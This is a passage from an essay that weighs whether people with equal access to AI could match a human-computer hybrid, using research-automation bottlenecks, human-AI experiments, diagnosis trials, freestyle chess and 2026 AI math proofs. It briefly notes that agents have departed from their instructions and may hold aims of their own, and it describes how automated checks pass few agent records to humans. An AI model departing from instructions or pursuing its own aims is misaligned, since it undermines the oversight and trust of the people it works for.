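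On jobs that need hardly any judgement, *s* approaches zero, but *h* would usually fall as well, because a person can give one instruction and check one result. The hybrid's lead, given by 1 + *h*/*s*, would therefore not necessarily be largest on these jobs, although it would grow without limit if *h* stayed fixed. Liang gives the example of known cyberattacks, which are mostly routine for a capable agent. A computer without the faculty, or anyone who owned one, could carry these out about as well as the hybrid.

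A lead matters more when decisions are urgent, as in high-frequency trading. Licklider thought a company president would want to work directly with a computer only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. But a military commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision.

### Bottlenecks in automated research

The values of 0.05 and 0.20 are invented. The closest thing to real values comes from work on how much AI can speed up AI research, where human researchers may become the bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the total and computing power is unlimited, researchers can achieve at most (1/*s*)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what they could without AI, where σ measures how easily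 more of one task can make up for less of another.

When σ is zero, doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, and the limit is Amdahl's 1/*s*. But researchers can sometimes make up for a shortage of good judgement by running many more experiments. With *s* at 0.05, Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for σ raises the limit from 20 to about 2,200, and the highest value in the range, 0.83, raises it to about 45 million. Amdahl's law could therefore greatly underestimate what a small amount of judgement can achieve with a very large computer. However, the preferred value comes from a model of how AI would automate the wider economy, so it is weak evidence about research.

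Substitution alone doesn't change the comparison between the hybrid and the aided human. In the worked example, the aided human spends 20 of 25 days at the interface, so they have a fifth as much time for judgement as the hybrid. Tadepalli's limit is proportional to the amount of human labour, so the hybrid's limit is still five times as high, whatever the value of σ. This assumes that each hour of judgement still comes with four hours at the interface, but people who replaced judgement with thousands of extra experiments might have to spend longer reading the results.

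Nobody has directly observed *s*, even for AI research. Tadepalli estimates how fast it is shrinking by using tests from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This inference treats a task's length as the measure of its difficulty, so short tasks that need real understanding, if any exist, would break the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that tests of this kind leave out ambiguous goals and the time researchers spend finding out whether an improvement worked.

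Computing power may also run short, although the worked example treats it as unlimited. Tadepalli asks whether better software could keep speeding up AI research without more computers or people. It did in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli doesn't regard that figure as a probability. In 80% of them, how efficiently AI used its computing power was a tighter constraint than the share of tasks it could do. A hybrid with a fixed amount of hardware could face the same constraint, and its lead would then be closer to the 2.4 in the table than to five.

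Research also needs computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if cleverer researchers and experimental computing are strong complements, a shortage of computing will hold the researchers back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, models how far thinking can replace experiments, and Tadepalli cites estimates from this work that range from no substitution to easy substitution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds no direct evidence of how much processes that take a fixed time could slow progress. So the waiting time, which had a large effect in the table, is also unmeasured.

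Forecasters disagree less about these bottlenecks than they might seem to. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times faster for overall AI progress to double. It takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times, and a statement by Anthropic to imply about 40. By Amdahl's formula, these figures imply that 38%, 43% and 49% of progress, respectively, depends on things other than the researchers' speed. Near 50%, where no speed-up would be enough to double progress, a small change in this share greatly changes the speed-up needed, so even a good measurement of *s* might not settle the disagreement.

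Data from inside an AI company is more direct but hard to interpret. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the doubling means that the same research takes half as long, judgement, interface and waiting together took up at most half of the original time. The figure doesn't show how that time was divided among the three, which determines the hybrid's lead.

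Asking staff how much time AI saves them is unlikely to help. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of its employees for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

There is better evidence that the interface between human and computer slows work substantially, though it doesn't show by how much. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude, the company's AI, wrote more code, human review became the constraint, which Anthropic called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The reviewers were slow because they had to read the code, and a hybrid with a direct connection to the computer might have read it much faster.

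Anthropic has since begun publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A person was involved in all the measured work, so *h* stayed above zero, but the index doesn't measure how many hours the supervision took.

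People can also spend less time on the interface by reading less. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that August. Each week, an automated system selected roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further checks, mostly by other programs, and passed about 50 to a human. A financier who supervised agents this way would spend very little time on the interface and could work almost as fast as a single hybrid, as long as the checking programs were reliable.

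## Controlled experiments comparing people, AI, and the two together

The formal models included the time a financier loses at the screen, but they assumed that the financier's decision would be as good as the one the computer could have made. People's decisions aren't always that good. A financier might overrule a correct valuation of the fleet or accept a wrong one, and less time at the keyboard wouldn't necessarily prevent either mistake.

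Researchers can measure how much of an AI's ability is lost when people use it by giving the same task to people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. If people using the AI do worse than the AI alone, they aren't getting the full benefit of its ability. If they do better, they have added something the AI lacked. No experiment includes a machine with both human-like intentionality and great computing power. The AI alone stands in for a computer without intentionality, so when people add something to it, the human-like understanding of a machine with both might add the same thing.

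### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that reported how well people, AI and the two together had performed. These papers covered 106 experiments and provided 370 comparisons.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so the three researchers converted every comparison to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

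The second comparison is demanding because researchers identify the better party after the results are in. At the start of a bid, a financier may not know whether a person or a computer is better at predicting what the founder's family will do. Relying only on the wrong one could cost more than using both.

When people were better than the AI, pairs outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, pairs did 0.54 worse than the AI alone but 0.74 better than people alone. One group of experiments in the review shows both patterns on different tasks, with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%.

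Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who couldn't spot a fake review would therefore have had many chances to overrule the AI's correct answer.

AI has improved a great deal since June 2023, so it is now better than people at more tasks, and at those tasks a person working with AI might do worse than the AI alone. People could still benefit at least as much from a better AI. The people judging hotel reviews would probably score higher with an AI that was right 95% of the time, even if they still scored lower than it did.

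The type of task mattered too. Pairs did 0.27 worse than the better party at decisions, where they chose from a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better at creating things such as text or images, but only 34 of the comparisons involved creation, and the true effect could be zero. The researchers think creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. A takeover bid involves both decisions and creative work, such as choosing which shareholder to approach first and drafting the offer letter.

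Results varied greatly between experiments, which these averages don't show. The review also excluded tasks that either people or AI could not do alone, because it needed a score for each working separately. Pairs could gain the most on such tasks.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the same 74 papers and disputes the pessimistic reading. It attributes the poor average largely to experiments that gave people little chance to learn. Most of the experiments did not tell participants after each answer whether they had been right. Human–AI pairs did relatively better when participants got this feedback.

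This seems plausible, because a person who sees 200 of an AI's answers but never finds out which were correct can't learn when to trust it. A financier who has used the same ship-valuation software for ten years, and has seen what the ships sold for, can judge this much better. But such feedback is harder to get about takeovers, because a financier may attempt only a few in a career.

### Diagnosis

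More recent comparisons in medicine use much stronger AI. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary of a case, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis.

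A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because saying that no result was available would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, counting it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

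Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading theory, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

Microsoft published the main results for MAI-DxO, its AI diagnostic system, in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

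The doctors were generalists who worked individually, but a hospital would usually pass such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The simulation also doesn't show whether patients would recover more often. Even so, a team would have to be very good to close a gap of 47 percentage points, and the system also had a large lead on the emergency cases.

The panel of five accounts for little of that lead. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt, and that the panel added about four points. The panel helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Organising the work well can therefore partly make up for a worse model, which could help a financier whose computer is a little behind the hybrid's.

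The physicians in the comparison had reference works but not MAI-DxO, so the results don't show how well a doctor would do with it. In principle, a doctor with GPT-5 could have scored 78.9% by typing in the short prompt, relaying messages between the model and the gatekeeper, and submitting the model's diagnosis unchanged. A doctor who tried to add their own judgment might score higher or lower.

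In an earlier experiment with 302 cases from the same journal, 20 clinicians did work with an AI. Two clinicians read each case. One could use search engines and standard medical references, and the other could also consult a language model designed for diagnosis. Each then listed up to ten possible diagnoses. The correct one was on the list 44% of the time with search and 52% with the AI as well. The AI's own lists included it 59% of the time, and those of clinicians with no help 34%. Clinicians with the AI therefore got about 70% of the improvement over working without help that they would have got by copying its list.

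The clinicians sent the AI only about three questions per case, averaging nine words each, so they can't have lost much time typing. The AI's replies averaged nearly 240 words. Some of the shortfall may have come from asking too little and some from leaving out diagnoses the AI had suggested, and faster typing wouldn't have fixed either problem.

AI has also done well on real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) covers a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave an OpenAI model the records of past patients from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. At arrival, when the least information was available, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76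 cases, compared with 55% for doctors. The model received only text and had no help from a doctor.

Diagnosis looks like the kind of everyday judgement for which Penrose thinks people use more than an algorithm. He could still be right about how doctors think. But if the sceptics are right that these systems understand nothing about illness, then a computer without human-like intentionality has outperformed people who have it, so intentionality did not give people a decisive advantage at this task.

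### Dividing the work

People can also give an AI part of a job rather than ask for its opinion on all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the researchers decided beforehand who would do which part. Pairs in these experiments did 0.22 better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, tested such a division on about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal. In the other, software first estimated the risk of cancer, and its estimate determined whether one or two radiologists would read the image. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

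Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, although this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial is unusually good evidence that people can get better results with less effort by using a machine. No group of women had their images read by the software alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists made full use of it.

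Dividing the work can also make the AI less effective. In an advertising experiment, images made wholly by AI were more effective than human-made images that AI had edited. An editor has to keep much of the original, which may have limited what the AI could do. In the earlier experiments, pairs had tended to gain on creative work like this. A financier willing to discard a plan for the bid might likewise do better to ask a computer for a new one than to have it polish the original.

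### Software developers

In most of these experiments, people received an answer and decided whether to use it. Software developers instead work with AI over a longer job, giving it instructions, waiting, then reading and correcting its code. For its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they could finish in an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

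The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This mistake is as worrying as the delay, because people who can't tell whether a machine is helping them will struggle to decide when to use it.

The result is now old, and METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval: 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Taken at face value, both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

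METR treats these results with caution because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. Including such tasks would have increased the measured time saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some of the keenest AI users from taking part. It concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

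Some developers couldn't easily say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an AI agent worked on it. Working in parallel like this could also help the financier in the earlier example, who spent 20 days at the interface. If part of that time is spent waiting for the computer, the financier can use it to think about the family or read another agent's report, which would reduce the hybrid's lead.

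Neither trial had AI do the tasks alone, so it isn't clear how much the developers contributed. Their supervision was worthwhile if an agent alone would have produced unusable code, but if it could have finished the same work, they might have saved much more time by leaving it unsupervised.

### What the results imply for equal access

The table gives each group's score as a percentage. Microsoft didn't test doctors together with its system, and the Swedish trial didn't test the software alone.

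| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Listing possible diagnoses for difficult cases | 34 | 59 | 52 |
| Diagnosing difficult cases in Microsoft's simulation | 36 | 83 | Not tested |
| Diagnosing emergency cases in Microsoft's simulation | 47 | 80 | Not tested |
| Detecting breast cancers | 73.8 | Not tested | 80.5 |

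Hankins and Deutsch both argued that people could use any computing power that a machine could. In the hotel review and diagnosis experiments, people had full access to the AI and gained much, but not all, of its ability. Access to the same computer therefore does not guarantee equal ability, even when people have enough time.

A small shortfall in accuracy can matter if it recurs over many judgements. Suppose one bidder makes 100 independent judgements with the AI's 73% accuracy on hotel reviews, and another makes 100 with the human-AI pair's 69%. The first bidder will get more right than the second about 71% of the time, or about 97% of the time if each makes 1,000 judgements. The difference would therefore matter more to a financier who trades all day than to one who makes only a few important choices, who would hardly notice it.

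The financier could avoid this shortfall by accepting the AI's answer whenever the AI is known to be better, and a hospital or investment firm could make that a rule. The rule would work for tasks with a long record of right and wrong answers, such as reading mammograms, but would be harder to apply to a hostile bid, which has no comparable record. The bird pictures also show that always deferring to the AI can cause more errors than it prevents. Deferring also gives up control over the decision, which is riskier if the machine might have its own aims.

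The gap between the AI and the pair does not measure the hybrid's advantage, because the hybrid's human-like faculty would also have to decide when to rely on its computer. If that faculty were as stubborn or as credulous as a person, it might overrule correct valuations as the financier does. The hybrid would then resemble the pair more than the AI alone, and it would lose accuracy for the same reasons.

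A direct connection might protect the hybrid by letting it see how the computer reached each answer. The evidence is discouraging, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference on average. But reading an explanation on a screen is a poor substitute for following a calculation from the inside. The hybrid might also have used its computer all its life, and so have had a lot of feedback about when to trust it, though a financier with long experience of one system would have some of the same benefit.

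The bird pictures are better evidence of what human-like intentionality might add to a machine. People raised the AI's score from 73% to 90%, so they must have had information that the AI lacked. But the gain may not have come from intentionality, because a second program that made different mistakes could also have raised the score. An experimenter could test this by replacing the person with another AI of equal accuracy and seeing whether the gain disappeared.

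In all of these tasks, somebody else had set the goal. The doctors had to find the disease, and the developers had to finish items on a list. A bidder for a company also has to decide whether it is worth the price and when to give up. The sceptics would expect intentionality to matter most for such decisions, so a computer's success at diagnosis doesn't show that it would make them well.

The people in these trials also had no opponent. A patient's illness doesn't change to avoid diagnosis, but a rival bidder who learned that the financier always accepted the computer's valuations could plant false maintenance records to mislead the computer. A person who insists on checking the computer's work may lower the score when nobody is cheating but still be useful when somebody is. The hybrid could be fooled the same way if it trusted its computer completely.

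## The record in chess and mathematics

Each controlled trial tested AI at one moment, whereas chess players have competed with computers as partners for more than twenty years. In that time, chess programs, or engines, have gone from slightly better than the world champion to far better than any human. Tournament results therefore give some idea of how long a person remains useful as the partner of a machine that already plays better.

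### Teams of people and chess engines

In June 2005, a computer called Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world rankings, with five wins and a draw, according to *The Year 2005 in Review*. The same month, two Hydra machines, one with 16 processors and one with 32, entered an online "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. Neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

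Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary PCs, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the field included grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player would normally lose almost every game. In the final they beat one of these grandmasters, Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a strong human colleague.

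The pair described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different continuations, and they compared several engines' evaluations of the best ones. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. They also tried to get past the "horizon effect", an engine's failure to account for what happens just after the last move it examines. In one game of the final, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The pair moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

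So they mainly contributed judgement about their machines and their opponent, and much less ordinary skill at chess. This is encouraging for the financier, who may not need to value ships better than the computer does, only to know when its valuations are wrong.

The evidence goes beyond one surprising win, which could be luck. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines playing alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'. The size of mistakes probably matters more, since a player can lose a game with one bad move after finding the best move 39 times.

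Some of those mistakes had nothing to do with chess. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games in which someone typed the wrong move, and one in which a player short of time resigned a slightly worse position, wrongly believing they had blundered. A hybrid with a direct connection to its computer wouldn't make typing mistakes, so an interface can make a person less accurate as well as slower.

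In 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control played without human help and came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying tournament, as Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came only sixth in the final. According to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007), the winners were the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the standard openings.

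A human-led team still won seven years later. Nickel's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams and a group of helpers finished a point ahead of 29 rivals, some of them engines playing alone. But entrants chose their own hardware and programs, so the team may have won partly because it had a better computer.

By 2017 the human contribution was hard to see. Twelve games into that year's event, the leader was an entry with no label to indicate a human partner, half a point ahead of a "centaur", the players' name for a human–engine team. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, which includes these standings, warns that the labels might be wrong, and half a point is a tiny margin. The human advantage seems to have faded some time after 2014, but these results can't date its end precisely. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so people may have remained useful partners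 for about 17 years after a machine beat the world champion.

### What correspondence chess shows

In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move and may use engines, so the time it takes to consult one hardly matters. Nearly all games between strong players now end in draws. In Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), players discuss an experimental tournament in which games start from set openings because, as one player says, "it would all be draws" otherwise.

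Shuffling the pieces at the start to make prepared openings useless doesn't always produce a clear winner either. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) describes a seven-player final of this kind that ran from August 2022 to June 2026. The usual tie-breaks failed to separate the leaders, so the organisers added one that favoured the lower-rated player.

The hybrid would presumably draw these games too. Its opponents have excellent engines and plenty of time, and if chess is a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake, no kind of mind can do better against them. This is the clearest case in which people with equal access to computing power would match the hybrid. But they would match it because both sides already play well enough that better play couldn't change the result. A hostile bid has no obvious point beyond which doing better stops helping, since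 a bidder can always find another shareholder to persuade or a cheaper way to borrow.

Chess may mislead in other ways too. The rules define winning, and both players can see the whole board. An engine can therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Nobody can practise dealing with the founder's family millions of times, or directly see what the family wants. So human partners may stay useful for longer in business than they did in chess.

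Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has argued that AI will remain a tool, partly because people still prefer to watch people play chess. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) replies that this preference matters in chess because the fans pay for it. Most buyers of labelled data, the marked-up examples that companies use to train AI, don't care who supervised the labelling. If human supervision adds 10% to the cost and nothing to the quality, a firm that drops it can undercut its rivals, even if most of the industry disapproves. The argument fails wherever supervision is worth more than it costs, as it probably was for freestyle chess teams in 2005, though the argument would apply to them now.

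### Who chose the mathematical problems

In mathematics, unlike in chess, someone has to decide which statements are worth proving and find ideas for proving them. Four results from 2026 show how people and AI systems divided this work.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In September, OpenAI published a proof, by about 10,000 agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

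Axiom Math, an AI company, and Anthropic each rewrote an existing human proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's proof was of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Anthropic's proof was of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s.

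People chose all four targets. After leaving Harvard, Alpöge told a Turkish television channel that solving the Riemann hypothesis was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on Fermat. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed their agents throughout.

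OpenAI's choice was more opportunistic. According to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They had a promising new model, so they set it to work on all the Millennium problems that were still open.

This fits the view of AI as a tool, although the systems chose many smaller goals themselves. The agents working on Fermat, for example, consulted a map of unproved statements and decided which to attempt next. A tool could do that too, since the smaller goals all served Peng's goal. But the four cases can't rule out that the systems had aims of their own, because a system with its own aims might still work hard on a problem it was given. In other settings, agents have departed from their instructions.

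### Who supplied the ideas

Alpöge contributed important mathematics to the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

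Alpöge hasn't published his prompts, so it is hard for others to judge how much his steering mattered. Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, though Anthropic reports that it unintentionally found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Alpöge's ideas may have made the difference in November, but Claude may also have improved since August, so the comparison is rough.

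OpenAI's staff mainly supplied strategy. They gave some groups of agents versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that required proving that fluids stay smooth, and gave other groups versions that required disproving it. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Cramton and Stephen had done something similar when they compared the opinions of different chess engines. Neither they nor OpenAI's staff needed to be better than the machines at chess or mathematics.

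The proof in the Fermat project followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so its central ideas came from earlier mathematicians. During the work, Peng's mathematical input was only occasional remarks about priorities, such as asking for one theorem "to be done soon". He contributed more to how the agents were organised. According to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project in their first attempts and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his Columbia colleagues had designed. It kept the map of statements and let agents find and reuse one another's work.

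Axiom's agents had to do more than translate the published record. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from it, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that a 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a claim that fails for one group. The AI filled the gap by proving a new theorem, working with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon and building on a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

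In all four cases, people contributed something that the systems needed or at least used. None of the projects also ran agents without people for comparison, so nobody can say how much worse the machines would have done alone. If mathematics follows chess, people's share of the work will shrink, and the Fermat project suggests that it is already small for some kinds of work.

### What the proofs imply about computation and understanding

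Claude and OpenAI's agents run on ordinary computers, and nobody has found a non-computational faculty in them. Yet they have helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and another question that had been open for about 90. Experts did not expect this so soon. Williams, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

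This is strong evidence against broad claims that computers cannot do creative mathematics. It also makes it harder to believe Landgrebe and Smith's claim that computers will never equal human intelligence. It doesn't refute Penrose's argument, which concerns truths that can't be derived from a machine's axioms.

Someone could object that the machines were only assembling human ideas. Before the Riemann proof, Ruthenis, an online commentator, called the AI results so far "conceptually stale", including the one on Navier–Stokes. On this view, they were extremely laborious constructions that used known approaches and taught mathematicians little. The Riemann proof is harder to dismiss in this way. Alpöge says he proposed combining two quite different ideas, so a sceptic could say that the insight was his and Claude only supplied the labour. But he also credits Claude with the crucial steps,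 which makes this objection less convincing.

People may have been able to prove the hypothesis unaided. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI. According to Williams, mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If it is correct, a human proved the hypothesis at about the same time.

Whether Claude understood the proof is a separate question. Alpöge had a correct proof, though he says he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out and that his own description of them "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, ran several independent checking programs and certified all 17 million lines the next day.

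Alpöge doesn't yet understand parts of his own proof, which briefly puts him in the position of Searle in the Chinese room, except that he knows what the theorem says and intends to learn the rest. The case makes it easy to see how something could produce a correct proof without understanding any of it, but it doesn't show that Claude did so. When Alpöge asked for a written version, Claude produced over 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. This might indicate a lack of understanding or only a lack of skill at explaining.

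The quick certification also supports Barak and Edelman's point that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. People could rely on the proof within a day, without following the argument. The financier has no program that can check a takeover plan, so would have to understand the plan or trust it.

### Access to the strongest models

OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is a good test of the equal-access premise because the company has described the resources it used. Its model was still in training and was "significantly more capable" than GPT‑6 Astra, the model OpenAI had released. Training began on 28 August, and four days later staff were using the model on the Millennium problems. Quanta Magazine confirmed in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the public had no access to it.

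Even people with the same model would have needed a lot of money. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in, while solving Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. Willison, a software developer, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so solving Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A bidder for a shipping company could afford that, but most mathematicians could not.

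OpenAI has withheld results as well as models. In October it announced that another unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes most of the fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted the result in November and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, nobody had yet released the AI's 1,147-page written proof. Other mathematicians could therefore be sure of the theorem but couldn't easily learn the ideas behind it and use them elsewhere.

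The gap is smaller in other cases. For Fermat, Anthropic used an internal model that it rates as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, part of a series it sells to the public. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, which would cost about $300,000 at the price Willison used. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions for three days to produce a Lean proof of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Ordinary customers can evidently do serious mathematics with AI, even if they can't match what the laboratories do with their newest systems.

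The leading companies have not stayed ahead of each other for long. OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October (Hindustan Times, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*), and Alpöge released the full proof about six weeks later. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. A lead of a few weeks is not a decisive advantage, although it could be enough to win a takeover bid.

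So the equal-access premise is true of only a minority of people. If the hybrid appeared inside a leading laboratory, the staff there could use computers as good as the hybrid's, and Hankins's argument would apply to them. The financier would be using an older model. Whether humanity could counter the hybrid would then depend on whether a few companies used their machines for everyone's benefit.

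Renting a computer also differs from owning one. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on fluid equations for a year, and the rumour about their work prompted OpenAI's effort. They had also used OpenAI's products. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved a related problem first, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI handled credit. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, denies trying to deny Alpöge credit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

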